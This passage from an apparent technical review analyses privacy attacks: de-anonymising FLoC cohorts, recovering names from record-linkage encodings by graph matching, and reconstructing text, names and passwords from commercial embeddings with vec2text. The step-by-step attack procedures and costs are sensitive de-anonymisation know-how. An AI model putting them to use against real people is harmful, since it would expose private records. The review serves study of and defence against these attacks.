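The second attack uses fake users to separate the target from the other real people in their cohort. Suppose a cohort contains 2,000 real people, too few for the server to split. The attacker adds 2,000 fake users to each half, which makes both halves large enough. The server then splits the cohort, and the target's new cohort number reveals one more bit of their hash. About 1,000 real people remain in the target's half. If the attacker repeats this, the target is the only real person left after about 11 rounds, because $2^{11}$ is 2,048.

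Fake users are easy to make if the server receives only hashes and cannot distinguish a person from a program. The attacker would need only one matching history for each half, since all the fake users in that half could share it. An attacker who can modify the browser could probably report the needed hashes without creating any histories.

The trial version had some obstacles to this attack. According to Chromium, the server counted only people whose browsing data Google logged through its sync service, so each fake user would have needed a plausible synced account. Turati and colleagues argue that requiring a Google account would defeat FLoC's purpose as a privacy measure, but the trial did use synced accounts to form cohorts. Cohorts also could not split during the trial, because Google did not recalculate them. Recalculating would have changed what the existing cohort numbers meant.

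The hash may also have limited the attack. Chromium calls the hash's 50-bit length "vestigial" because the system only ever used the first 20 bits. If that limit was fixed, a cohort defined by 13 bits could split at most seven more times, leaving about 16 of 2,000 people, and a cohort defined by 20 bits could not split at all. The attack is therefore a serious objection to a permanent FLoC that regrouped people regularly, but nobody could have carried it out in full in 2021.

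### Guessing which films people watched

The integer program can return an implausible history, because it only requires the right hash. The third attack therefore starts from plausible histories, which Turati and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce. A GAN is a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce realistic examples while the other learns to tell them from real ones. They then used the integer program to cut each generated history down to the largest part that has the target's hash.

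They had no public collection of browsing histories, so they used film histories from the MovieLens dataset, which Google had also used to evaluate FLoC. They trained the GAN on 120,000 histories, each containing up to 32 of the 5,000 most-watched films. For the test, they took five histories that the GAN had not seen, computed a 15-bit SimHash of each, and generated at least 200 matching histories per target.

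| Source of the lists | Films per list before using the hash | Of these, in the target's history | Films per list after using the hash | Of these, in the target's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random films | 32 | 0.20 (under 1%) | 17 | 0.17 (about 1%) |
| GAN | 27 | 2.39 (about 9%) | 15 | 1.77 (about 12%) |
| GAN, trained for longer | 27 | 1.93 (about 7%) | 15 | 1.33 (about 9%) |

The paper's main claim is that the attack reconstructs at least 10% of the browsing history for at least 30% of users. But the test had only five targets, so any share of users would be a multiple of 20%, and the 30% must refer to generated lists. About 28% of the lists that matched the hash contained more than 10% of the target's films, compared with about 50% of the lists straight from the GAN, which had no information about the target. By this measure, using the hash made the attack worse, because the integer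 program discarded nearly half of each list, including some correct films.

The share of correct films on each list, which rose from about 9% to about 12%, is a better measure of what the hash contributed. Cutting the GAN's lists from 27 films to 15 at random would have left 1.33 correct films on average. Cutting them with the hash left 1.77, a little under half a film more per list. The effect is probably real, since the share also rose for the other two sources. But the evidence comes from five people, and the results varied a lot between them.

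Only about three points of the 12% result count as a leak from the hash. The GAN reaches 9% without the hash, from its knowledge of what people usually watch, so 9% is the prior-only baseline here. Turati and colleagues suggest random lists as the baseline, but these score only 1%, which makes the leak look much larger than it is.

Turati and colleagues expect a real attacker to do better than they did, since Google, for instance, has far more data and computing power. An attacker could also repeat the attack every week, and a site that kept appearing in the guesses would be more likely to be real. They could not test this with film data, because people often revisit websites but rarely rewatch films. The repeated attack would also need its own baseline, since a GAN that has learned that nearly everyone visits YouTube would guess YouTube every week, even for someone who never visits it.

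### What 15 bits can reveal

Any attack could have gained only a limited amount from the hash, because a 15-bit hash has only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible values. An attacker without the hash could guess it, with at least a 1 in 32,768 chance of being right, and then proceed as if the hash were known. So knowing the hash cannot make a full reconstruction more than 32,768 times as likely. There are about $2^{238}$ ways to pick 27 films from 5,000, and learning the hash reduces this to about $2^{223}$. Real tastes are more predictable than random picks, but a full history almost certainly still contains far more than 15 bits of information.

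Fifteen bits would be enough to name one film out of 5,000, which takes about 12.3 bits. SimHash does not use them that way, because it spreads them over the whole history. For a history of $m$ items, the chance that one item's random number has the same sign as the total is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

In a history of 30 items, each item agrees with a given bit of the hash 56% of the time, while an item outside the history agrees 50% of the time. Over 15 bits, a film that the target watched therefore matches an average of about 8.4 bits, compared with 7.5 for any other film, so the signal is real but very weak.

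Shorter histories leak more. The chance is 62% with seven sites and 100% with one. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik warned that a cohort number computed from only a few sites is easy to reverse by guessing, and noted that the minimum at the time appeared to be three. The trial's minimum of seven sites reduced this risk.

Fifteen bits are much more useful for recognising a person. An attacker who guesses someone's complete history can check the guess against the hash, which an unrelated history would match only about once in 33,000 tries. Cohort numbers also help with fingerprinting, which recognises a browser without cookies from details such as its network address and device type. The digital-rights group EFF calculated that the trial's cohort numbers would give fingerprinters around 15 extra bits. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, so a few different cohort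 numbers from the same person might be enough.

### Following a device from week to week

Berke and Calacci tested this kind of linkage. A person's browsing changes, so the cohort number changes too, and a website can store each new number in an ordinary cookie of its own. Two sites, or a tracker present on both, can then compare their stored sequences. Their toy example has six devices, two cohorts and a minimum of three devices per cohort:

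| Device | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every week, each cohort contains three devices, as k-anonymity requires. But after two weeks devices 1 and 6 have cohort sequences that no other device shares, and after three weeks all six do.

Berke and Calacci used a year of browsing data from 93,808 US devices, which the research company Comscore had collected in 2017 with the owners' permission. They split the year into four-week sequences and kept the 305,312 that had at least seven domains in every week. They ran their own version of Google's grouping procedure on these, with a minimum cohort size of 2,000. More than half of the sequences were unique after three weeks, and 95% were unique after four.

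These results are striking because the data produced only 97 to 100 cohorts a week, compared with nearly 34,000 in Google's trial. If cohorts were equal in size and assigned at random each week, about 73% of the sequences would be unique after three weeks and nearly all after four. The actual figures are lower, presumably because people's habits persist and one week's cohort partly predicts the next. But people's cohorts still changed enough to identify nearly everyone within a month.

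Privacy would probably have been worse in real-world use. With the minimum cohort size fixed at 2,000, more users mean more cohorts, and the share of unique sequences rose as Berke and Calacci increased the sample from 20,000 to 200,000. With 33,872 cohorts, more than a billion two-week sequences are possible. The share of unique sequences also rose when they added the device's US state, a crude stand-in for a browser fingerprint. But a tracker would have to see the same device on both sites in the same weeks, so people who visited a site only occasionally would have been harder to follow.

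Attribute inference gave a different result. Berke and Calacci found that browsing differed significantly between racial and income groups. They then applied Google's own test for sensitive cohorts, which flags a cohort if a group's share of it exceeds that group's share of the population by more than 10 percentage points. They found that FLoC did not concentrate people by race or income more than chance would, but cautioned that the test may not capture the whole risk. Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* describes one way the test could fail. A cohort might look normal overall while its French-speaking members are much more likely than others to visit a sensitive kind of site.

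FLoC revealed interests, as it was designed to. During the trial, the advertising company Criteo followed a cohort of about 10,000 people and found that the group's main topics were gaming, technology and books at the start, and technology, gaming and news five weeks later.

### From FLoC to Topics

Google dropped FLoC in January 2022. In *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox* (2022), Goel, a product director at Google, announced a replacement, Topics, which drew on the FLoC trials and outside feedback. With Topics, the browser picks a few subjects, such as "Fitness", from the person's browsing, so websites no longer receive a number derived from a hash. Google's *Topics* (2022), a help page for advertisers, cites better privacy as a reason for the change. Berke and Calacci complain that Google explained little and published no privacy analysis of the trial.

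Turati and colleagues thought Topics appeared to avoid FLoC's main weaknesses, its reliance on k-anonymity and the leak through the hash, although Google had not yet specified it precisely enough for a full evaluation. They were less hopeful about repairing FLoC. They thought a trusted server would not have helped, because every website would still have seen the cohort number. Adding noise to the hashes before grouping them would have hidden individual hashes, but they thought it would not have stopped the attack with fake users.

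In October 2025, Google announced that it would also retire Topics on Chrome and Android, along with most of its other replacements for tracking, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The following month, Xiao (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, reported that about 13% of page loads used Topics, mostly because of a few advertising scripts that appear on many sites. By June 2026 the figure had fallen to 4.9%, and Xiao proposed replacing the code with an inactive stub from Chrome 152.

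Chrome has kept third-party cookies, which Google designed FLoC to replace. Xiao gives this as a reason to expect that fewer sites would use Topics, since advertisers can still use the cookies to target people by interest.

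## Secret-key encodings for linking records about people

The vehicle checkpoints and FLoC used hash functions that anyone could compute. Organisations that link records about people usually add a secret key, so that an outsider who guesses a name can't encode it and look for a match.

Databases often share no identity number, so finding out which of a hospital's patients also appear in a death register means comparing names, birth dates and addresses. These details contain typing errors and change over time, and privacy rules usually forbid the institutions from showing them to each other. In privacy-preserving record linkage, each institution therefore encodes the details with a shared key and sends the codes to a third party, the linkage unit, which does not have the key.

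In *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022) describe a division of work in which the linkage unit receives codes with random record numbers and reports which numbers belong to the same person. An analyst receives the medical data and sees the record numbers, but neither the names nor the codes. The most likely attacker is therefore the linkage unit or someone who steals its files.

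*Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) lists some of the systems in use. One in the United States used cryptographic hashes to link about seven million health records from six organisations. Systems in Australia and Brazil used Bloom filters, a similarity-preserving code. The Australian system linked the health records of over a million patients, and the Brazilian system linked the official records of about 114 million citizens.

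### Three ways to encode "pete"

The encodings below all start by splitting text into pairs of neighbouring letters. The name "pete" becomes the set {pe, et, te}, and "peter" becomes {pe, et, te, er}. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets is 3/4. Linkage systems often use the Dice coefficient instead, which is twice the number of shared elements divided by the combined size of both sets. Here it is 6/7, or about 0.86. A typing error changes only a few letter pairs, so a misspelt name stays similar to the correct one.

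A Bloom filter is a row of bits that are all 0 at first. For each letter pair, several keyed hash functions each pick a position, and the program sets the bits there to 1. Suppose there are 12 bits and two hash functions, which pick these positions:

| Letter pair | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|
| pe | 2 | 6 |
| et | 4 | 9 |
| te | 6 | 11 |
| er | 1 | 8 |

The code for "pete" is 010101001010, with five 1s. "Peter" also sets positions 1 and 8, which gives 110101011010. The two codes have a Dice coefficient of 10/12, or 0.83, close to the 0.86 for the names' letter pairs. Both "pe" and "te" set position 6, and in longer records such collisions make the codes more alike than the texts. A typical system uses 1,000 bits and 10 to 20 hash functions.

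Tabulation MinHash uses secret tables of random bit strings. To give a letter pair a number, the program hashes the pair, uses pieces of the hash to pick one string from each of several tables, and combines the strings with XOR, which gives 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1. It then keeps only the last bit of the record's smallest number. If "pe", "et" and "te" receive the numbers 6, 3 and 13, the smallest is 3, or 0011 in binary, so the program keeps 1. It repeats this with new tables for each of the 1,000 bits in the code. If two records have Jaccard similarity $J$, a given bit agrees with probability $(1+J)/2$, because different minimums still have the same last bit half the time. For "pete" and "peter", the probability is 87.5%.

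Two-step hashing gives each hash function its own row of bits instead of merging the rows into one. With the positions above, "pete" has 1s in columns 2 and 4 of the first row, columns 9 and 11 of the second, and column 6 of both. A keyed hash then turns each column that contains a 1 into a whole number that depends on the column's position and its pattern of bits. The code for "pete" is the set of these five numbers. "Peter" has the same five and two more, so the Jaccard similarity of the codes is 5/7, or 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the names.

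### Recovering names from similarity scores

Even with a key, the same name always produces the same code. If a database encodes surnames separately, the most common code probably belongs to the most common surname. One early attack on Bloom filters recovered the 934 most frequent of 7,580 German surnames. Encoding a person's whole record as one code makes repeats rarer but doesn't hide which records are similar.

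Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation*, showed how much similarity scores alone can reveal. Britain's Office for National Statistics had replaced names with keyed cryptographic hashes, which don't preserve similarity. To allow for misspellings, it also made tables of similarity scores between the original names. It described the approach as "designed to resist all currently-feasible attacks".

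Anyone with a list of names could calculate the same scores, because the formula is part of a standard statistics package. Culnane and colleagues did this for about 351,000 Australian surnames, keeping only the scores of fairly similar names. More than 56% of the surnames had a unique set of scores. An attacker who found such a set in the table would know the name behind the hash.

An attacker can also work outward from one known name. "Smith" is easy to spot by its frequency, and it had scores with 206 other names, 196 of which could then be identified. To test what happens when the attacker knows only some of the names, Culnane and colleagues built a table of 390,523 names and gave the attacker a random part of the list:

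| Share of names the attacker knew | Share of those recovered |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93% |
| 70% | 87% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 0% |

The attack made no wrong matches. At 20%, it started from 23 distinctive names and recovered 24,191. At 10%, it found no names to start from, although a more thorough search might have found some.

Culnane and colleagues worked with tables they had made themselves. The statistics office published its method but kept the real tables in a secure research environment, which still protected the data. Culnane and colleagues recommended that nobody use such tables outside a secure environment.

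### Matching two similarity graphs

With the other encodings, nobody hands out a table of scores, but the linkage unit calculates one to do its job. *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Vidanage, Christen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses these scores and an ordinary list of people from the same population, such as a voter register, but doesn't need the key.

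Suppose the list contains "pete", "peter" and "petra", and the attacker holds three codes, A, B and C:

| Names | Similarity | Codes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| pete and peter | 0.86 | A and B | 0.88 |
| pete and petra | 0.57 | A and C | 0.62 |
| peter and petra | 0.50 | B and C | 0.55 |

The only assignment that puts the similarities in the same order is A for "pete", B for "peter" and C for "petra". In a large database, the attack has four steps:

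1. Join every two codes whose similarity is above a threshold, to form a similarity graph. Do the same for the names on the list.
2. Describe each point in both graphs by its surroundings, such as how many neighbours it has, how similar they are to it and how many neighbours they have themselves. Leave out points with too few connections to be distinctive.
3. Compare the descriptions across the two graphs and pair each code with at most one name. To save time, the attack first uses SimHash to sort similar descriptions into groups.
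4. Rank the pairs by confidence and read off the names.

The attack works better if the attacker corrects for how the encoding distorts similarities. The attacker can measure this distortion by encoding the list of names with their own key and seeing how the similarities change. This requires guessing settings such as the number of hash functions, which the attacker can often estimate from the codes or find in published descriptions.

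Vidanage and colleagues tested the attack on a synthetic European census of 25,343 people. The table shows the share of all records that it identified correctly, averaged over many settings:

| Encoding | First and last name | With correction | First and last name and street | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | 21.5% | 39.8% | 10.0% | 67.3% |
| Tabulation MinHash | 54.0% | 55.1% | 32.9% | 33.4% |
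| Two-step hashing | 27.2% | 58.8% | 0.4% | 22.5% |

Pairing codes and names at random would get about one record right, so nearly all of the correct matches are due to leakage. Without the correction, tabulation MinHash leaked the most because its similarities are closest to the true ones, and more accurate similarities make the two graphs easier to match.

### How far the two lists must overlap

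In these tests, the attacker's list contained exactly the same people as the encoded database. Even the most realistic test used two snapshots of a voter register, taken two months apart, with the same 100,000 voters in each. Such an attacker already knows who is in the database and learns only which code belongs to whom. Linking codes to people is serious if the codes are attached to other data, but for a prison register or a medical study, the main secret may be who is in it.

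Heng and colleagues tested the attack on lists that differ. They measured overlap as twice the number of people on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists. They encoded 4,000 simulated people with Bloom filters and gave the attacker a list of the same 4,000 plus varying numbers of others. The attack was perfect at 100% overlap but identified nobody once the overlap fell below 90%, which takes about 890 extra people. When the records came from one neighbourhood, the attack still had some success at 88%, perhaps because relatives who live together have similar records and so form more distinctive groups.

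They also proposed an easy defence, adding fake records to lower the overlap. Adding 25% fake records to an encoded database cut the attack's success from 100% to zero. They concluded that graph matching should not stop people from using these encodings in practice.

The failure of one program does not seem enough to support this conclusion. Many of the descriptions the program compares, such as the number of neighbours, change whenever someone adds people to the list. The attack by Culnane and colleagues looked for exact scores, and it recovered 69% of the attacker's names at an overlap of 57% by the same formula. Bloom filters give noisier scores, so the attack would not carry over directly, but a low overlap alone does not make the graph uninformative.

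Two of the same researchers later helped develop a stronger attack, in *R+R* (Schäfer, Armknecht and Heng, 2024). A program learns a position for each record from its neighbourhood in the graph, instead of using a fixed list of features. The attack then rotates one set of points until it best fits the other, much as some attacks on neural embeddings do. The published code, SchaeferJ's *Graph Matching Attacks Against Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, allows for lists that overlap only partly, and a powerful laptop can run it on up to 5,000 records. Armknecht and Schäfer now say that most of these encodings, including Bloom filters, tabulation MinHash and two-step hashing, are no longer considered secure.

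A further defence is to encode different groups of people with different keys, so that an attacker can't compare records across groups. A German research project, *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, found that this makes attacks significantly less successful. It also found that very simple attacks work better against the encoding in German cancer registries than earlier publications had suggested.

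### Bloom filters with added diffusion

In *Strengthening privacy-preserving record linkage using diffusion* (2023), Armknecht, Heng and Schnell tried to hide the graph itself. Their scheme, BAD, encodes each record as a Bloom filter, then computes each bit of the final code as the XOR of up to ten filter bits chosen by a secret random matrix. Nearly identical records still have similar codes, but for two records of typical length with a Dice similarity of 0.5, only about 50.3% of the code bits match, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated records. Most edges of the graph disappear, and at the recommended settings the ordinary graph matching attack identified only 2 of 1,000 records.

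Armknecht and Schäfer found another way to connect the codes. The matrix preserves XOR, so XORing two final codes gives the same result as XORing their Bloom filters and then applying the matrix. When few letter pairs set the same bit, the XOR of several Bloom filters is close to the Bloom filter of the letter pairs that appear in an odd number of the records.

For example, in the records Mary Smith, Mary Brown, Peter Smith and Peter Brown, each first name and surname appears twice, so their letter pairs cancel. Only the four pairs that join the end of a first name to the start of a surname remain. The XOR of the four codes should therefore contain unusually few 1s, which the attacker can see without the key. The attack searches the codes for such groups, searches the list of names for groups whose letter pairs nearly cancel, and joins the members of each group with edges. It then matches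 the graph of codes to the graph of names with the method from *R+R*.

The new attack identified 90.5% of 1,000 records at the recommended settings and 91.6% at the most favourable settings, in less than an hour. The usual test datasets don't contain enough of these groups, so Armknecht and Schäfer built one that does, using 1,000 of the 2,000 possible combinations of 40 first names, 25 surnames and 2 cities. In a real register with birth dates and street addresses, such groups are probably much rarer. The 91.6% is therefore evidence that the scheme can fail badly, but not an estimate of how many people in a typical hospital database it would expose. Raising the number of hash functions from 10 to 20 also stopped the attack.

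### SAUL, the proposed replacement

Armknecht and Schäfer's own scheme, SAUL, gives every letter pair several secret random strings, one for each of several layers. Within a layer, each bit of the record's code is the majority vote of its letter pairs. The program then combines the layers with XOR. Suppose there are two layers and four bits:

| Letter pair | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| pe | 1010 | 0011 |
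| et | 0110 | 1010 |
| te | 1100 | 0110 |
| Majority | 1110 | 0010 |

The XOR of 1110 and 0010 is 1100, which is the code for "pete". The recommended version has four layers and 1,024 bits.

A majority vote is the same as adding 1 for each 1 and subtracting 1 for each 0, then keeping the sign. Each layer is therefore a SimHash with a secret key. If two records of equal length have Dice similarity $s$, a bit of their four-layer codes agrees with probability

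$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin s\right)^4$$

At $s = 0.5$, the codes agree on about 518 of 1,024 bits on average. Unrelated records agree on about 512, give or take 16, so the similarity is nearly undetectable. At $s = 0.9$, the codes agree on about 644 bits, which is easy to detect. About half the bits are 1 whatever the length of the record, and the majority vote prevents letter pairs from cancelling as they did in BAD.

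Armknecht and Schäfer define security through a game. The attacker chooses two databases in which the same pairs of records count as matches, with the same similarity scores. The attacker then receives an encoding of one of them, chosen at random, and must say which it is. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. BAD fails this test because the new attack could perfectly distinguish a database in which half of the 1,000 records were combinations of others from one without such structure. Against SAUL, the same attack did no better than guessing, and neither graph matching attack beat chance in the other tests once there were at least three layers.

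The definition has an important exception, which lets a code reveal how similar matching records are. Armknecht and Schäfer think this may be tolerable because fewer than 0.5% of record pairs in typical databases have a Dice similarity of 0.5 or more. But 0.5% of a million records is 5,000, so each record could still have many neighbours, although SAUL would hide all but the closest. Culnane and colleagues needed only the scores of similar names for their attack. SAUL's security probably depends on how many near-duplicates a database contains, and its designers acknowledge that they have no proof of security.

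SAUL is fast and loses little accuracy. When Armknecht and Schäfer matched 24,613 simulated customer records to a reference list, it scored 97.7% on a measure that combines missed and false matches, compared with 96.4% for BAD and 99% for plain Bloom filters. SAUL encoded 100,000 records in about 14 seconds.

### Learned embeddings of letter pairs

*Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge, 2025) replaces part of the hashing with a small neural network that learns an embedding of 300 numbers for each possible letter pair. The scheme converts each embedding into bits, keeps the bits at 15 randomly chosen positions for each letter pair, and sets the rest to 0. A record's code has a 1 wherever any of its letter pairs has one, as in a Bloom filter. In the paper's example, "peter" has 12 ones and "pete" has 9, all of them shared, so the Dice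 similarity of the codes is 18/21, or 0.86, exactly the same as that of the two names' letter pairs.

They ran the graph matching attack by Vidanage and colleagues on seven pairs of datasets, assuming an attacker with the same data and settings. Their scheme resisted the attack better than Bloom filters and tabulation MinHash on all seven. It also did better than two-step hashing on short records, such as names, but worse on long ones, such as research paper titles. Learning the embeddings did not remove the leak, because the codes must still preserve similarity.

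Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge argue that the linkage unit could not easily recover names even if it knew every step of the encoding, because several letter pairs contribute to the same bits. But if it knew the agreed settings, including whatever makes both institutions' random choices identical, it could still confirm guesses by encoding every name on a public list and looking for exact matches.

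## Recovering text from embeddings with a trained inversion model

Record-linkage systems can keep their key secret, but anyone can buy access to a commercial text encoder. Since 2020, researchers have used such access to train models that turn embeddings back into text. Song and Raghunathan (2020) recovered 50% to 70% of the words in short texts, but not their order (*Information Leakage in Embedding Models*). Li, Xu and Song (2023) produced fluent sentences close in meaning to the originals (*Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*). Later that year, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*). A token is a word or a piece of one, so these texts were about 25 words long.

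### From loose words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan's simplest attack is a neural network that predicts from an embedding which words in a vocabulary the text contained. A more accurate version predicts one word at a time, using its earlier predictions. Li and colleagues tried both on chat messages and on questions and answers from Wikipedia. Both recovered mostly words such as "the" and "I", and neither recovered more than 3% of the named entities (names of people, places, organisations and so on). An attack can therefore recover half the words of a text and reveal very little about it.

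Li and colleagues instead fed the embedding to GPT-2, a language model, where it normally receives the first word, and trained it to write out the original sentence. The model recovered about 40% of the named entities in the chat messages and 15% of those in the Wikipedia texts. One Wikipedia question asked for the population of Fresno in 2010. Most of the reconstructions asked for a city's population in 2010, but seven out of ten got the city wrong.

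They also trained GPT-2 on the same chats as something close to a prior-only baseline, giving it the first word of each message and the conversation so far, but no embedding. It recovered 23% of the words, compared with 60% to 72% for the attack, so most of what the attack recovered came from the embedding.

### How vec2text works

The method of Morris and colleagues, vec2text, uses two models, an inverter and a corrector. Both start from T5, a language model that is small by current standards, with about 220 million parameters. The attack on a stolen embedding has four steps:

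1. The inverter reads the stolen embedding and writes a guess at the text.
2. The attacker submits the guess to the encoder and receives its embedding.
3. The corrector reads the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the guess itself. It then writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings match or a set number of rounds is over.

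To train the corrector, the attacker runs the inverter on millions of known texts, embeds its guesses, and teaches the corrector to produce the true text from each guess.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, who was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen:

| Round | Similarity to the stolen embedding | Birth date in the guess | Birthplace in the guess |
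|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |

The third guess lacks only a comma. In the fourth round the similarity reaches 1, so the attacker can be almost certain that the text is right, because two different texts rarely have the same embedding. This is a form of guess confirmation in which a trained model chooses the next guess.

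Most of the exact recovery depends on re-embedding the guesses. In one test, the inverter alone recovered 1.5% of texts exactly, and 50 rounds of correction raised this to 52%. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without the embeddings of its guesses, it recovered only 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered, since the attack recovered 50% of texts after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, about the same as when it started from the inverter's guess.

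The 92% result also needed a wider search, in which the attacker keeps several guesses instead of one, uses the corrector to generate several new versions of each, and carries forward those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. This raised exact recovery from 41% to 92% for the encoder GTR-base. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated this test with the published models in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and got 94%.

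### What the attacker needs

The attack requires pairs of texts and embeddings for training, query access to the encoder during the attack, and computing time.

Morris and colleagues trained their inversion model for GTR-base on five million Wikipedia passages. *ALGEN* (2025) says vec2text needs one to five million samples and the attack by Li and colleagues needs 100,000. An attacker who can query the embedding model can make these pairs of text and embedding from public text, although *ALGEN* treats them as leaked data, which would make the attack hard to carry out. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens cost $35 at 2023 prices.

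Queries during the attack are also cheap. With eight guesses in parallel and 50 rounds, the most Morris and colleagues tried, the attacker embeds up to 3,200 candidates per text. At the same prices, this costs about one cent for a 32-token text.

The attack's largest requirement is computing time. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train the two models for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and about 773 processor-hours in total for three encoders. A small research group could manage this, and an attacker has to train the models only once per encoder. Newer attacks need few training pairs or none, but according to a survey in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every attack that reconstructs text still needs either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs.

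### Measuring a reconstruction

Four scores are common in this research, and they can disagree sharply about the same reconstruction.

- Exact match is the share of texts that the attack reproduces perfectly. Elaasar and Lopes ignore differences in capital letters and surrounding spaces.
- BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four words in the reconstruction, and finds what share of each also occurs in the original. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers it if the reconstruction is too short.
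- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The score combines its share of the original with its share of the reconstruction.
- BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It matches every word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

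Suppose the original text is "Please book a second scan for the diabetic patient Anna Weber", and an attack returns the same sentence with "Anna Becker" at the end. Ten of the eleven words are right, as are nine of the ten two-word runs, eight of the nine three-word runs and seven of the eight four-word runs. BLEU is therefore

$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{7}{11}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89$$

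or 89 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A much looser reconstruction could do the patient more harm:

| Reconstruction | Exact match | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Right patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please book a second scan for the diabetic patient Anna Becker | No | 89 | 91 | No |
| Anna Weber needs another scan for diabetes | No | 0 | 22 | Yes |

The looser sentence gets a BLEU of 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the original. BERTScore would probably also be higher for the sentence with the wrong name, since the only difference is one surname replaced by another.

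The similarity between embeddings, which the attack uses to guide its guesses, is no better as a measure of recovered text. The second guess about Nabo Gass had a similarity of 0.99 but gave the wrong birthday and town. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an attack without a trained inverter produced texts with similarities of 0.85 to 0.96 to noisy target embeddings but a BLEU score of only about 1 out of 100.

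### Results for current commercial encoders

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes published a test of vec2text on two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base, an older open model. For each encoder they trained an inverter and a corrector on about 8.8 million short web passages. They then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, which is roughly 15 to 20 tokens. The general and health-related instructions came from a public collection of user instructions, and a language model reworded the general ones to make the paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly:

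| Texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Many other reconstructions were close to the original. For the health-related instructions and the OpenAI encoder, BLEU was 63 and ROUGE-L was 86. In one of the paper's examples, which may not all come from the test set, a sentence about a novel's publication in London in 1847 came back with every fact right but the place and date in a different order. In another, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as one about its symptoms and treatment. Errors did more damage in code, because even a small one can make a program invalid.

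The 47.4% figure comes from health-related instructions, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes selected these instructions by searching for words such as "symptom" and "doctor". Such questions often follow a pattern, which may be why they were easier to recover, although the experiment did not test this.

The figures come from one training run per encoder, so it is unknown how much they would change with another. With 800 texts per category, the choice of texts could shift a result like 24.5% by about three percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between the OpenAI encoder and GTR-base on instructions, but enough to explain the small differences on code. The encoders differ in too many ways to say why OpenAI's leaked the most. Its embeddings are the longest, at 1,536 numbers compared with 1,024 for Mistral's and 768 for GTR-base's, but Elaasar and Lopes did not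 test shorter versions of the same embedding.

They ran no attack without the embedding, so there is no prior-only baseline. This matters little for exact matches, because a model with no information about the text would almost never produce a particular 70-character sentence. It matters more for BERTScore, which was above 87 for all prose, because even unrelated English sentences tend to score fairly high.

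A determined attacker could probably recover more. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one guess at a time. With 50 rounds and a wider search, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 66% of a set of Quora questions averaging 16 tokens. They attacked an older OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but their results for GTR-base show how much a wider search can add.

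### Names and passwords

Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the recovery of names or numbers, but earlier tests on other encoders did. Morris and colleagues attacked GTR-base embeddings of hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with invented names. The attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. Without the corrector, the inverter recovered only 11% of the names. Specialist terms and details such as the time of a treatment were harder to recover.

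Passwords are a harder test, because many have no meaning for an encoder to preserve. Seputis and colleagues tested vec2text on real passwords from a 2015 leak, graded by strength in an existing dataset. They had not trained the attack on passwords. From text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings, it recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "mafia4", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. It recovered none from GTR-base embeddings, perhaps because the inverter for that encoder had seen less training data. At least for the OpenAI encoder, the results contradict the belief that embeddings keep only the meaning of a text.

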